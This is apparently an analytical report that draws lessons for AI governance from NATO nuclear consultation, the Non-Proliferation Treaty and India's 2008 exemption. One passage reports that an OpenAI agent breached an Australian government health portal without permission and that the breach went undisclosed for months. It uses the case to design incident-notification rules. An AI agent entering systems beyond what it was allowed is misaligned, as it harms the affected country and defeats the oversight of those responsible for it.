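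Chancellor Ludwig Erhard made matters worse in 1964 by saying publicly that West Germany and the United States would share weapons between themselves if NATO could not agree. That December, President Lyndon Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies, and leaked his own classified instructions to a newspaper so that Soviet leaders would see them. Britain then proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force, built mainly from British and American bombers and submarines. Johnson concluded that any plan that suited West Germany would be unacceptable to Britain, and vice versa.

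### McNamara's Special Committee

On 31 May 1965 McNamara proposed that four or five defence ministers should study how allies could take part in nuclear planning. He had not described the idea to the other governments beforehand. By the autumn ten countries wanted to join, and the planned "Select Committee" became the Special Committee. France refused to take part. The committee could make recommendations to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, but could not make decisions.

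Ten ministers were too many for secret talks, so the important discussions moved to a smaller working group on nuclear planning. The United States wanted to limit the group to itself, Britain, West Germany and Italy. The Dutch government, which wanted a seat for the Netherlands, had instructed its minister to insist on including a smaller country. The ministers drew lots for a fifth seat, and Turkey won it. Canada also wanted to join but instead got places in two less important groups, on information and on communications.

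The Americans mainly offered information. *A nuclear education*, a history of the group's origins, describes how little American officials had told their allies in the 1950s about the weapons in NATO's own war plans. The officials gradually concluded that this ignorance had caused some of the alliance's worst tensions. At the committee's first meeting, on 27 November 1965, McNamara listed the nuclear stockpiles in Europe by type, location and the nationality of the forces that would deliver them. He also gave the numbers and explosive power of America's long-range weapons.

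The working group met in Washington in February 1966 and began with questions from the countries that had no nuclear weapons. They wanted assurance that an attack on them would bring a timely nuclear response, that nobody would start nuclear strikes too early, especially from their territory, and that all members would share the risk of devastation as equally as possible. The first two wishes were in tension, since a faster response is more likely to be premature. McNamara said afterwards that he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years.

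In April the group met in London to discuss tactical weapons, using evidence from British war games held in Germany. The ministers agreed that it was hard to predict whether NATO would gain by using such weapons first in anything short of general war, because of fallout on allied territory and the danger of escalation.

West Germany's tone changed over these months. Its defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, had said in November 1965 that the committee could not replace a shared nuclear force. In February he repeated that consultation alone would not satisfy his country, but by April he did not think it necessary to say so again. In July he let the ministers drop shared weapons from the permanent group's draft mandate, provided the record showed that the group could still discuss them.

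### The permanent group

On 14 December 1966 NATO's defence ministers created two permanent bodies. The Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee was open to every member, and the seven-seat Nuclear Planning Group did the detailed work beneath it. The press releases collected in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017) list the group's first members as the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey, for a term of eighteen months. Greece would take over Turkey's seat partway through. Under the American plan that Hughes described, the first four would stay permanently while the other seats rotated.

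The group first met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. McNamara led the discussion of long-range weapons and missile defence, and his British counterpart, Denis Healey, led the one on tactical weapons. The Turkish minister led the one on atomic demolition munitions, nuclear explosives for blocking an enemy's advance, which Turkey might have had to use on its own soil. West Germany's new defence minister, Gerhard Schröder, led the discussion of the role of host countries. The members without nuclear weapons therefore set out the problems that concerned them most, as well as hearing American briefings.

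Healey gave the agreed statement to the British Parliament a few days later. In it, the ministers noted that the group allowed governments "to exert a direct influence on nuclear planning" and that the United States intended to keep its allies fully advised about its arms talks with the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1967). The statement did not oblige the United States to do so, and it gave no ally a say over whether to fire nuclear weapons.

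### What consultation could satisfy

Hughes had thought beforehand that such a body could satisfy most of West Germany's remaining wish for prestige. NATO had just abolished its Standing Group, an inner circle to which West Germany had never belonged. The new group would be the only inner circle left, and West Germany would be a permanent member.

Hughes was more guarded about security. Regular talks could make the allies more confident that the United States would defend them, and could teach each side what worried the other. But this depended on the alliance finding a way to consult in time during an emergency, which it had not yet done. Consultation also could not provide joint ownership of weapons, which Bonn called a "hardware solution". And it could not remove the doubt about what an American president would do in a war, which he considered inherent in the relationship.

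He concluded that a permanent body "may well suffice", largely because West Germany wanted less than it had a few years earlier. The threat of war seemed more distant, and governments were looking for better relations with Eastern Europe. Bonn also knew that its allies would give little support to reviving the Multilateral Force and that France would fiercely oppose it. West German pressure for hardware had been easing since the spring of 1965, months before the committee first met, so consultation may have sped up this change but cannot have started it.

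Hughes was also writing a forecast, ten months into the experiment, for a government that had proposed it. What happened afterwards is better evidence.

### Rival explanations for West German restraint

The simplest alternative explanation is that American protection made a West German bomb unnecessary, but protection alone often failed to keep states from seeking nuclear weapons. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, notes that 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued them during the Cold War. Some of the 12, including West Germany, hosted large numbers of American troops and nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of American soldiers stood between West Germany and the Soviet army, and an attack on the country would have killed many of them.

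Gerzhoy argued in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. In Miller's summary, the threat works when the ally depends heavily on its protector and believes it will stay protected if it gives up the bomb. An important piece of evidence is that in February 1968 Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told the West German politician Rainer Barzel that a country which refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its own weapons would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed.

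Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, doubts that this threat was decisive. West German leaders had already decided against a national bomb, and Barzel's written summary of the meeting for Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger left the threat out. West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November 1969 under Kiesinger's successor, Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with Eastern Europe and needed the signature to make that policy believable in Moscow. By then the Nixon administration was applying little pressure, which, according to one American document, reduced "emotional resistance" to the treaty.

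Lanoszka accepts that dependence on the United States limited what West Germany could do. Brandt feared that a refusal would isolate his country, and Kiesinger admitted privately that nobody could hold out against a superpower in the end. Gerzhoy and Lanoszka therefore disagree about whether Washington had to make threats, but both rely heavily on West Germany's need for American protection to explain the outcome. Lanoszka explains the timing of the signature better, because West Germany signed after a change of government in Bonn, not after a new threat from Washington.

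Neither explanation gives the planning group a leading role. Lanoszka describes its creation as a defeat for Bonn, which had wanted a share in control but got only discussion. Nine months after the group first met, the mood in West Germany's defence council was "heavy and despondent" over the draft treaty, and West Germany obtained changes to it before signing. Miller adds that dropping the Multilateral Force seems to have weakened American assurances and led Bonn to consider nuclear weapons again, so replacing the force with consultation may have temporarily raised the risk that West Germany would seek them.

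The group probably had a narrower effect. It let West Germany stop asking for shared weapons and still get something in return, which removed an obstacle to the treaty. The participation condition helps show why a small benefit could matter. In the earlier illustration, the offer was only just enough, so it would have failed without the 1 that a voice was worth. Consultation can also raise an outsider's confidence in the parties' promises. But if the outsider could gain 14 by going alone, the voice and the added confidence would not be nearly enough to make the offer worth accepting.

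Italy is a useful check because it had a seat in both the working group and the permanent group from the start. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975. In the early 1970s it began developing Alfa, a ballistic missile large enough to carry a nuclear warhead, and test-fired it in 1975 and 1976. The missile does not prove that Italy planned to build a bomb, and Italy never built one. But it kept the option open for years while its ministers attended the meetings. If Hughes was right that Italy mainly wanted to be included, the seat gave it what it wanted, and there was no reason to expect it to give up anything more in return.

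### The NATO-Russia councils

In 1997 NATO was about to invite Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join, over Russia's objections, and it offered Russia a consultative seat. That May the two sides signed the Founding Act, which set up a Permanent Joint Council for regular consultation. The act allowed for joint decisions where appropriate, but stated that neither side had a veto over the other's actions.

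The council broke down within two years. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over the conflict in Kosovo, despite Russian opposition, and Russia suspended its participation. Russian officials also disliked the format, because NATO's members would agree on a position among themselves and then present it to Russia.

The two sides tried to correct this in 2002 with a new NATO-Russia Council. Russia sat as one of twenty equal members, and the council could act only if all agreed. This gave Russia a veto over the council's action on subjects such as terrorism and rescue at sea. But the allies still decided among themselves the questions Russia cared about most, including who could join NATO.

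NATO suspended the NATO-Russia Council's regular meetings after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, and ended practical cooperation after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The council met on 12 January 2022 to discuss Russian demands over Ukraine and NATO's expansion. Russia launched its full-scale invasion six weeks later.

The second council had stronger rules than the Nuclear Planning Group and still failed, so the rules cannot be the main reason for the different outcomes. West Germany needed American protection and feared the same enemy as the United States. It disagreed about how the alliance would defend it. Russia had its own nuclear arsenal, did not need NATO and objected to what the alliance was doing. Being heard was of little use to Russia when the other members had already decided to go ahead.

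A better-designed council might not have changed Russian policy, which had causes well beyond the council's meetings. The comparison suggests that consultation on AI is worth trying with states that depend on the parties' models or protection and share their fear of accidents. A near-rival that objects to the limit itself is closer to Russia's position, and it would take a large enough offer or penalty to change its decision.

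### Choosing members, secrets and procedures

Keeping a consultative body small lets its members share secrets but offends more governments. NATO combined a small planning group with a committee open to all members. Before that, in July 1966, it had convened the whole Special Committee, partly to give ministers outside the working group a sense of taking part, and had circulated many of the working group's documents. An AI body could similarly include all interested states in a general forum and limit sensitive material to a group of perhaps seven or eight states.

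Permanent seats give status and let officials build knowledge, so they suit the outsiders whose cooperation matters most. Rotating seats reach more outsiders but benefit each holder less. Drawing lots settled an awkward dispute in 1965, but it could also have given a seat to a country with little at stake. A body could also tie seats to contribution, as the Antarctic Treaty does by granting later joiners consultative status only if they carry out substantial research. For AI, contributions might include hosting data centres under inspection or running an institute that tests models.

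Members have to learn something that isn't public. McNamara's stockpile figures showed that the United States was serious without enabling anyone to build a weapon. The AI equivalent would be test results, incident records and the reasons for a proposed limit, but not the model itself or the details of a repeatable attack. The parties will share only what they can tolerate being leaked. SWP (2025), a German research institute, similarly argues that nuclear protection has to be tolerable to the state that gives it as well as reassuring to the partner. NATO's experience suggests that balancing the two can be harder than convincing the enemy.

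Timing probably matters more than any of this. The parties can easily act on an objection they hear before deciding, but afterwards they would have to reopen a bargain among themselves. NATO's first council with Russia was weak because it heard Russia's objections after the allies had already agreed. If the United States and China wanted to change a cap on training, they could send the draft to outsiders thirty days before adopting it, with a shorter period for emergencies. Hughes's warning about timely consultation applies here, because a procedure that works only in calm periods will fail when members most want it.

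Ministers meet rarely, so others have to do the work between meetings. NATO used the ambassadors already posted to its headquarters as the ministers' deputies. A small permanent staff could also prepare papers for governments that have few AI specialists. Without such a staff, the best-informed party would write most of the documents, and the other members would struggle to question them.

The easiest improvement would probably be to require the parties to answer outsiders' objections in writing, within a fixed time, and say whether they had changed the plan and why. The parties would still make the final decision, but they would find it harder to hear objections and do nothing. Outsiders could also use the written replies at home to justify their cooperation.

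### Recognising an empty forum

A consultative body can meet regularly and still have no influence. The clearest sign of this is that nobody can name a decision it changed. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group had at least some influence. In 1969 Britain and West Germany drafted a paper on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, and it became the basis of guidelines that NATO adopted later that year, although the American president could still have ignored them in a war.

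Other signs appear earlier. Members hear of decisions from the press, or receive briefings with nothing secret in them. The agenda covers only subjects everyone already agrees on. Governments begin to send junior officials instead of ministers, which suggests that they no longer expect to learn or influence much. When a crisis comes, somebody cancels the meeting. Russia and NATO have each done this, and each time they lost a place to talk when they had the most to discuss. A body meant to handle dangerous incidents should therefore have a rule that keeps its channel open whatever else the members suspend.

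Attendance and friendly statements are poor evidence of whether a consultative body works. Russia attended in January 2022, and von Hassel repeatedly complained about a committee that his government kept using.

### Incident notification and the Australian health portal

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. Australia was a friendly outsider that needed the information sooner, and belonging to Washington's AI coalition had not secured it a prompt warning.

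The three-month gap could have arisen because OpenAI did not notice the breach, because it noticed but did not tell the American government, or because it told officials who did not pass the information on. Each failure needs a different remedy. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not cover incidents it never discovers, so companies would also have to keep records of what their agents do and search those records. NATO's working group on information found a similar problem in 1966. It concluded that the facts governments needed in a crisis were generally available somewhere in the alliance, but that NATO had to handle them better.

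The channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia, because even the broad trigger that Paul Triolo expected would cover only intrusions in those two countries. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Australia signed in September, asks governments to share incident reports but sets no deadline.

A useful notification rule must be much more specific. The periods below are illustrative, although European data-protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report many personal data breaches to a regulator.

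| Question | Possible rule | What it would have meant for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | An AI agent enters a computer system in another country without permission, whatever the damage | The June breach would have qualified without proof of harm |
| How soon? | Within 72 hours of discovery, with updates as facts emerge | A warning well before September, if OpenAI found the breach promptly |
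| Who sends it? | The company tells its own government and the affected government at the same time | Canberra would not have had to wait for Washington to pass the news on |
| What does it contain? | The systems entered, the data exposed and whether the agent is still active | The portal's operators could have checked their records and closed the gap |
| What follows? | The company's government answers written questions within 30 days | Australia could have asked what would prevent a repeat |

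The trigger for a notice is the hardest part to settle. If it covers every stray connection, officials will receive so many notices that they stop reading them. Limiting it to serious damage would leave the company to judge the harm in somebody else's system, which it has a reason to underestimate. Brief automatic notices for all unauthorised access, with full reports for government, health and power systems, would reduce both problems. Companies and their governments would still dislike admitting fault, so the rule would need a penalty for late notice that outweighs the embarrassment of giving notice early.

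Notification also differs from the consultation that NATO practised, because nobody can consult about an accident before it happens. Prior consultation could still cover activities that lead to accidents. A laboratory that planned to test agents with access to the open internet could tell the other members beforehand what safeguards it had and whom to call if one failed. Australia could object before the test, and the laboratory's government would have to reply.

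The United States and China could offer some of this without adding members to their dialogue. Each could promise that if an AI agent from its territory entered a third country's systems, it would warn that country. They would reveal less to that country than to a full member. A state in Australia's position would benefit more from a prompt warning than from a place at a meeting three months later.

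## Trading technology for restraint in the nuclear field

A seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave West Germany information and a chance to be heard. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it signed in 1969, offered every state without nuclear weapons more tangible help, with reactors, fuel and training, in return for a promise not to build a bomb. Almost every country has since joined, but it is hard to tell how much of their restraint is due to the technology.

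### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing civil nuclear technology through an international agency. Secrecy had already failed, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. In *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’*, Brown (2012) traces the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, to that speech. The agency helps its members use nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they do not divert it to weapons.

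These tasks conflict because civil and military programmes use much of the same equipment. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to a few per cent, and a practical warhead needs at least 80. The same machines can enrich it to either level. Reactors also produce plutonium. The IAEA treats almost all of it as usable in weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*.

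In the treaty talks, the United States and the Soviet Union at first sought only to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states that lacked them. They had agreed on this by the end of 1966, and they offered those states nothing in return. Many of those states objected, including several that American intelligence had estimated in 1958 could build a bomb within ten years. Argentina called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The superpowers then added promises on civil technology and disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

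| Subject | States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Must not pass them on or help others make them | Must not make or acquire them |
| Inspection | No duty to accept it | Must accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material |
| Civil technology | Must help other members obtain it | May develop it and receive help |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | Same duty, but no weapons to give up |

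The promises are not equally enforceable. If inspectors find that a state is breaking its obligations, the IAEA's board can refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Thirteen of the 35 seats on its board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. By contrast, nobody inspects the nuclear powers' progress on disarmament. American and Soviet stockpiles together kept growing for well over a decade after the treaty took effect.

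The historian Dane Swango doubts that the treaty traded technology for restraint. The United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified, and it went on helping some states outside the treaty. Swango is probably right about the early years. Suppliers began to insist on membership of non-proliferation agreements only after India's nuclear test in 1974, and the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of civil nuclear technology then persuaded some states to join. Before that, outsiders had little reason to sign in order to get help, because suppliers did not require membership.

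### Stafford and Trager's model of sharing

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the political scientists Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager asked when a technological leader would gain by giving knowledge to a rival. In their model, two states, a leader and a laggard, can do AI research in each period. Ordinary discoveries bring a steady benefit. At some point neither state can foresee, one more discovery produces "transformative AI", which gives the winner a lasting advantage and does the loser lasting harm. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both.

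Under the deal studied, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently.

One of their numerical cases illustrates the incentives. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Research costs 1 per period and has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, and accidents from it reduce each side's payoff by 0.25 on average. Each state values the next period's payoff at 95 per cent of this one's, so an extra 0.45 in every later period is worth 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 today.

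A laggard that keeps researching loses 1.25 per period, including losses from its own accidents, and gains an expected 0.4 × 8.55 = 3.42. It will therefore carry on even with no hope of reaching transformative AI first. The deal gives it discoveries at the same average rate without that loss, but it has to give up its chance of being first. It refuses if it is only one discovery behind, because that chance is worth more than avoiding the loss, and accepts if it is two or more behind.

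The leader is tempted to cheat just after making a discovery, when it can gain 8.55 by refusing to share. The laggard then returns to research and catches up on old discoveries at the same average rate as before, causing accidents that reduce the leader's payoff by at most 0.25 × 19 = 4.75. Because this loss is smaller than the gain, fear of accidents alone will not keep the leader sharing. It must also fear losing the race. That fear is strong enough when the gap is two, but not when it is three or more.

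Both sides accept the deal only when the gap is exactly two. Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*. Higher stakes can also make cooperation easier. In this case, the loser of the race incurs a loss of 4 in every later period. If the loss were only 1, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader would never share, because it would have too little to fear.

Other values give different results. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share even with a laggard that is very far behind. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no deal is possible, whatever the gap.

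### Why knowledge can work where money fails

A leader could also pay the laggard to stop, without sharing its own discoveries. The leader would then have less and less reason to pay as the gap widened. The laggard can foresee that the payments will end once it is too far behind to resume the race, so it would restart before then. The leader can foresee this too and would stop paying even earlier, so the deal may collapse before it begins. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat. Payments can still work where discoveries come slowly, and in some cases only payments work.

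The deal can hold without perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but an accident would expose it. The deal can still hold if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or severe. In another extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also be stable for some parameter values, but a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to hand over, and the laggard cannot distinguish that from cheating.

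Such a deal is possible in the model, but governments cannot measure a gap in knowledge to within one discovery, and they may disagree about its size. Neither side will see a reason to trade technology for restraint if the leader thinks it is far ahead and the laggard thinks it is close behind. The Trump administration's confidence in its lead over Chinese chipmakers, combined with a Chinese belief that catching up is possible, could produce this deadlock.

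Stafford and Trager apply their model to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the nuclear powers agreed to share technology because several states were close to a bomb, while most others were far enough away to find civil help a good exchange for restraint. However, they understate the importance of one difference between the model and the nuclear case. In the model, the dangerous discovery is always ahead of the leader, and a laggard that receives old knowledge stays as far behind as before. The knowledge needed for a bomb did not change after 1945, so every reactor or training course could bring the recipient closer to it.

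Sharing backfires when it shortens the path to the forbidden technology more than it reduces the desire to pursue it. It could also make a laggard less cautious by closing the gap with the leader. Using a companion model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a laggard that is not very capable avoids using a risky technology until it catches up.

### Did civil help spread the bomb?

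The strongest evidence that nuclear sharing backfired comes from *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009). Fuhrmann analyzed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to seek and build nuclear weapons, especially when they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood, so he concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

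Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, which earlier studies had left out. States that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making fuel and handling it after use, were more likely to pursue weapons. The IAEA may therefore have facilitated the misuse that its inspections are meant to detect.

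*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to Fuhrmann from four scholars. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had argued in his own study that the danger lay in a much narrower class of "sensitive" assistance, such as help with plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. If Kroenig is right, a supplier designing an offer can share most of its technology and withhold a few dangerous parts, but if Fuhrmann is right, even the parts that seem harmless carry some risk.

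Civil programmes can also make a state less likely to build a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that they add technical skill but attract attention, so other governments are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort. They also give a state more to lose, because suppliers can cut off its fuel. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil cooperation may often hamper weapons programmes in developing countries. For example, foreign training gives a country's best scientists the contacts they need to leave.

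It is also unclear whether the help or the desire for weapons came first, since a government that wants a bomb has a reason to ask for a reactor. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, another study using the same agreements, Fuhrmann (2009) found that suppliers tend to help allies, enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. He found very little sign that they chose recipients to prevent the spread of weapons. Some recipients may therefore have had dangerous neighbours and wanted weapons before any help arrived.

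There are also few cases to study. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them, so a few countries can change a statistical result. A large relative effect may also be small in absolute terms. If help doubled a country's yearly chance of starting a weapons programme from 0.5 to 1 per cent, 99 in 100 recipients would still not start one that year.

### Did the treaty restrain its members?

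Members of the treaty have rarely built nuclear weapons, but the states that join tend to be those that would have complied anyway. This *selection problem* can make a treaty look very effective even if it has no effect.

Suppose 80 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are tempted to build them. All 80 join the treaty, as do 10 of the tempted states. The treaty changes no state's behaviour, and half of the tempted states in each group, members and non-members, start weapons programmes. Five of the 90 members (under 6 per cent) therefore have programmes, compared with five of the ten non-members (50 per cent). Someone who simply compared these rates would conclude that the treaty cut the risk by almost nine-tenths.

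Selection distorts the evidence on civil nuclear help in the other direction, making reactors look dangerous even if they made no difference. If all 20 tempted states ask for reactors, along with 30 of the others, ten of the 50 recipients will have weapons programmes and none of the states without reactors will.

Researchers disagree about the treaty's effect. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a count by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu of 13 quantitative studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

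Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for selection in their 2016 study. They used each state's other treaty commitments to estimate its willingness to accept such limits, and accounted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a government's general willingness to join treaties may not reflect a private decision about nuclear weapons.

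Kaplow (2015) argues that treaties can be useful even if they only reveal what states already want. Other states learn little about a state's intentions when it signs one agreement, but they learn more from its choices across many related agreements. A government that knows its neighbour does not want a bomb has less reason to seek one itself.

Inspection provides other evidence. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Several have tried, however, and Iran enriched uranium almost to weapons grade while a member.

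The treaty probably restrained some states, and civil nuclear help probably made some more capable, but neither finding settles whether the exchange was worthwhile. Most studies estimate the effect of help while holding treaty membership constant, or the reverse. But the exchange changes both together, because the offer of help can bring a state under inspection that would otherwise have stayed out. Someone designing a similar exchange needs to know how much restraint and extra capability the whole package produces, and nobody has measured that convincingly.

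### Standard terms, separate deals and exclusion

Governments offered different states different bargains. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why by treating the nuclear powers as a single buyer of restraint. What they must offer a state depends on how much it would lose by giving up the bomb, which he ties mainly to its rivalry with a neighbour. A single treaty is quicker and easier to negotiate than separate deals, but it has to offer every member enough to satisfy the most reluctant one, while separate deals can give each state only what it needs to agree.

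Suppose five states would need benefits worth 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 to give up nuclear weapons, and a sixth would need 20. Each state's restraint is worth 12 to the founders, and each negotiation reduces their total gain by 3.

| How the founders win over the first five states | Benefits paid | Cost of negotiating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty worth 7 to each | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| Five separate deals | 19 | 15 | 34 |
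| A treaty worth 3 to each, with extra deals for two | 22 | 9 | 31 |

The mixture is cheapest. Including the sixth state would cost 23 and bring in only 12, so the founders leave it out. They may also punish it, because a penalty for staying outside lets them offer less to the others.

Verdier finds the same three groups in the history of the treaty. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco had little use for a bomb and joined quickly on the standard terms. Sweden could have built one but was content to hold back if others, above all West Germany, did too. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it announced that it would buy a plutonium extraction plant from France, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep American troops in South Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

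A state can sign, accept the benefits and then cheat, so the founders must also deter cheating. Suppose a bomb would be worth 5 to a state after subtracting the cost of building it, and staying outside would bring a penalty of 2. Benefits worth 3 are enough to make the state join. If inspectors would miss cheating one time in five, the founders must threaten a penalty of at least 3.25 for cheating. If inspectors would miss it half the time, that penalty must be at least 7. A harsher penalty for staying outside makes cheating harder to deter, since it brings in more reluctant members.

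Verdier tested his account using data on when countries ratified the treaty. The data covered up to 157 countries, 151 of which eventually ratified it. His statistical model estimates how each factor changes the rate at which nonmembers join.

A country in a lasting rivalry with a neighbour joined at a rate 41 per cent lower than that of a similar country without one. A defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union raised the rate by 71 per cent, while a typical increase in American aid raised it by only about 4 per cent. Larger and richer countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join.

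The results support Verdier's three groups but are weaker evidence that the extra deals caused states to sign. Most of the guarantees predated the treaty, so the superpowers had not offered them in exchange for signatures, and close allies might have signed anyway. Contrary to the theory, members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, joined at a rate 57 per cent lower than other countries, and he had no ready explanation.

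He also found that the rate halved between 1977 and 1991, when supplier countries were competing for sales and had largely stopped coordinating their export rules. This fits the theory, since states had less reason to join if they could buy what they wanted without doing so. But the rate's later recovery coincided with the end of the Cold War, which may explain part of it.

### India's test and its separate deal

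India was in the excluded group for more than thirty years before it got its own deal. In the 1950s Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not inspect the reactor. India extracted plutonium from the used fuel and exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

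India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, so the test did not violate it. Canada thought India had broken its promise of peaceful use and ended nuclear cooperation. The test also came seven years too late for the treaty to recognise India as a nuclear power, so India could join only by giving up its weapons.

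The main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on a list of exports to control. But the group soon stopped meeting for thirteen years. Verdier notes that President Jimmy Carter's administration exempted India from sanctions. In 1992 the revived group adopted a much stricter rule. Its members would sell reactors and fuel to states other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if those states accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India would not accept inspection of its weapons programme, and its power reactors later ran short of uranium.

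In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to end India's isolation. India would separate its civil and military facilities and open the civil ones to inspectors. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 members and decided by consensus, exempted India from the rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that had held out for stronger conditions.

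India gained access to foreign uranium and reactors, and something close to acceptance as a nuclear power. In return, it opened 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, to inspection. The other eight and its weapons programme remained uninspected. Critics pointed out that importing fuel for the civil reactors would let India use more of its own uranium for bombs.

The United States gained a closer partner in India as China grew stronger. It had also hoped to sell reactors, but American companies built none there over the next decade, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

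The gains for non-proliferation were smaller. India promised not to export enrichment or plutonium-extraction technology to states that lacked it, and repeated its pledge not to test nuclear weapons. It had not tested since 1998, so the pledge mostly confirmed what it was already doing. India accepted no limit on producing material for bombs.

Other governments soon used the exemption to support their own claims. Pakistan asked the United States for a similar deal, but Washington refused because of Pakistan's history of leaking nuclear technology. China then agreed to sell Pakistan more reactors, arguing that a contract made before China joined the group in 2004 allowed the sale. From 2009 Pakistan also blocked talks on a treaty to ban the production of bomb material, citing the advantage India had gained. Israel had proposed general criteria in 2007 under which it might have qualified for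 an exemption too.

The dispute resumed in 2016, when India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself. Pakistan applied within days. China insisted that members first agree on a common rule for states outside the treaty, and both applications stalled.

The exemption showed that a state could refuse the treaty, build the bomb and still obtain much of the civil trade that others had received for agreeing not to build one. A government that had accepted full inspection in 1970 got nothing extra for its restraint. Holding out did hurt India, which spent decades with limited access to foreign technology. The treaty did not collapse, and no member left because of the exemption; North Korea had announced its withdrawal earlier, in 2003.

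### Choosing between one offer and several

The table of six states assumes that the founders know what each state needs and that no state objects when another gets more. India's case shows why the second assumption is unsafe. If the founders give the fifth state benefits worth 7, the three states that settled for 3 each and the one that settled for 6 could all demand 7 as well. Meeting those demands would add 13 to the 10 that the founders already spend on benefits and negotiation for the fifth state, so they would spend 23 for restraint worth 12. A separate deal makes sense only if it is worth more than the founders would spend on both the deal and the claims it is likely to prompt.

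A standard offer should therefore come first, designed for the many states that need little persuasion. Raising it until the most reluctant state accepts wastes money on the rest. In AI, most countries that host no frontier laboratory and make no essential component should probably get the standard terms. A near-rival or an indispensable supplier such as the Netherlands may be worth a separate negotiation, because the agreement could fail without its cooperation.

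A special deal for one party should add to the common obligations, not replace them. South Korea received American protection but still had to accept inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India gained civil nuclear trade while staying outside the treaty, which gave Pakistan a much stronger argument for equal treatment. If a supplier of chipmaking machines receives special access to AI models, it should accept the same limits and incident reporting as everyone else.

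Founders should also publish the conditions for an exception before anyone asks for one, without naming a country. The 2008 exemption applied only to India, so Pakistan and Israel could say that politics had decided it. The conditions can still be demanding, and might require a clean export record, inspection of all large data centres and several years of compliance. They should not reward the ability to cause harm, because that would encourage states to acquire that ability before they negotiate.

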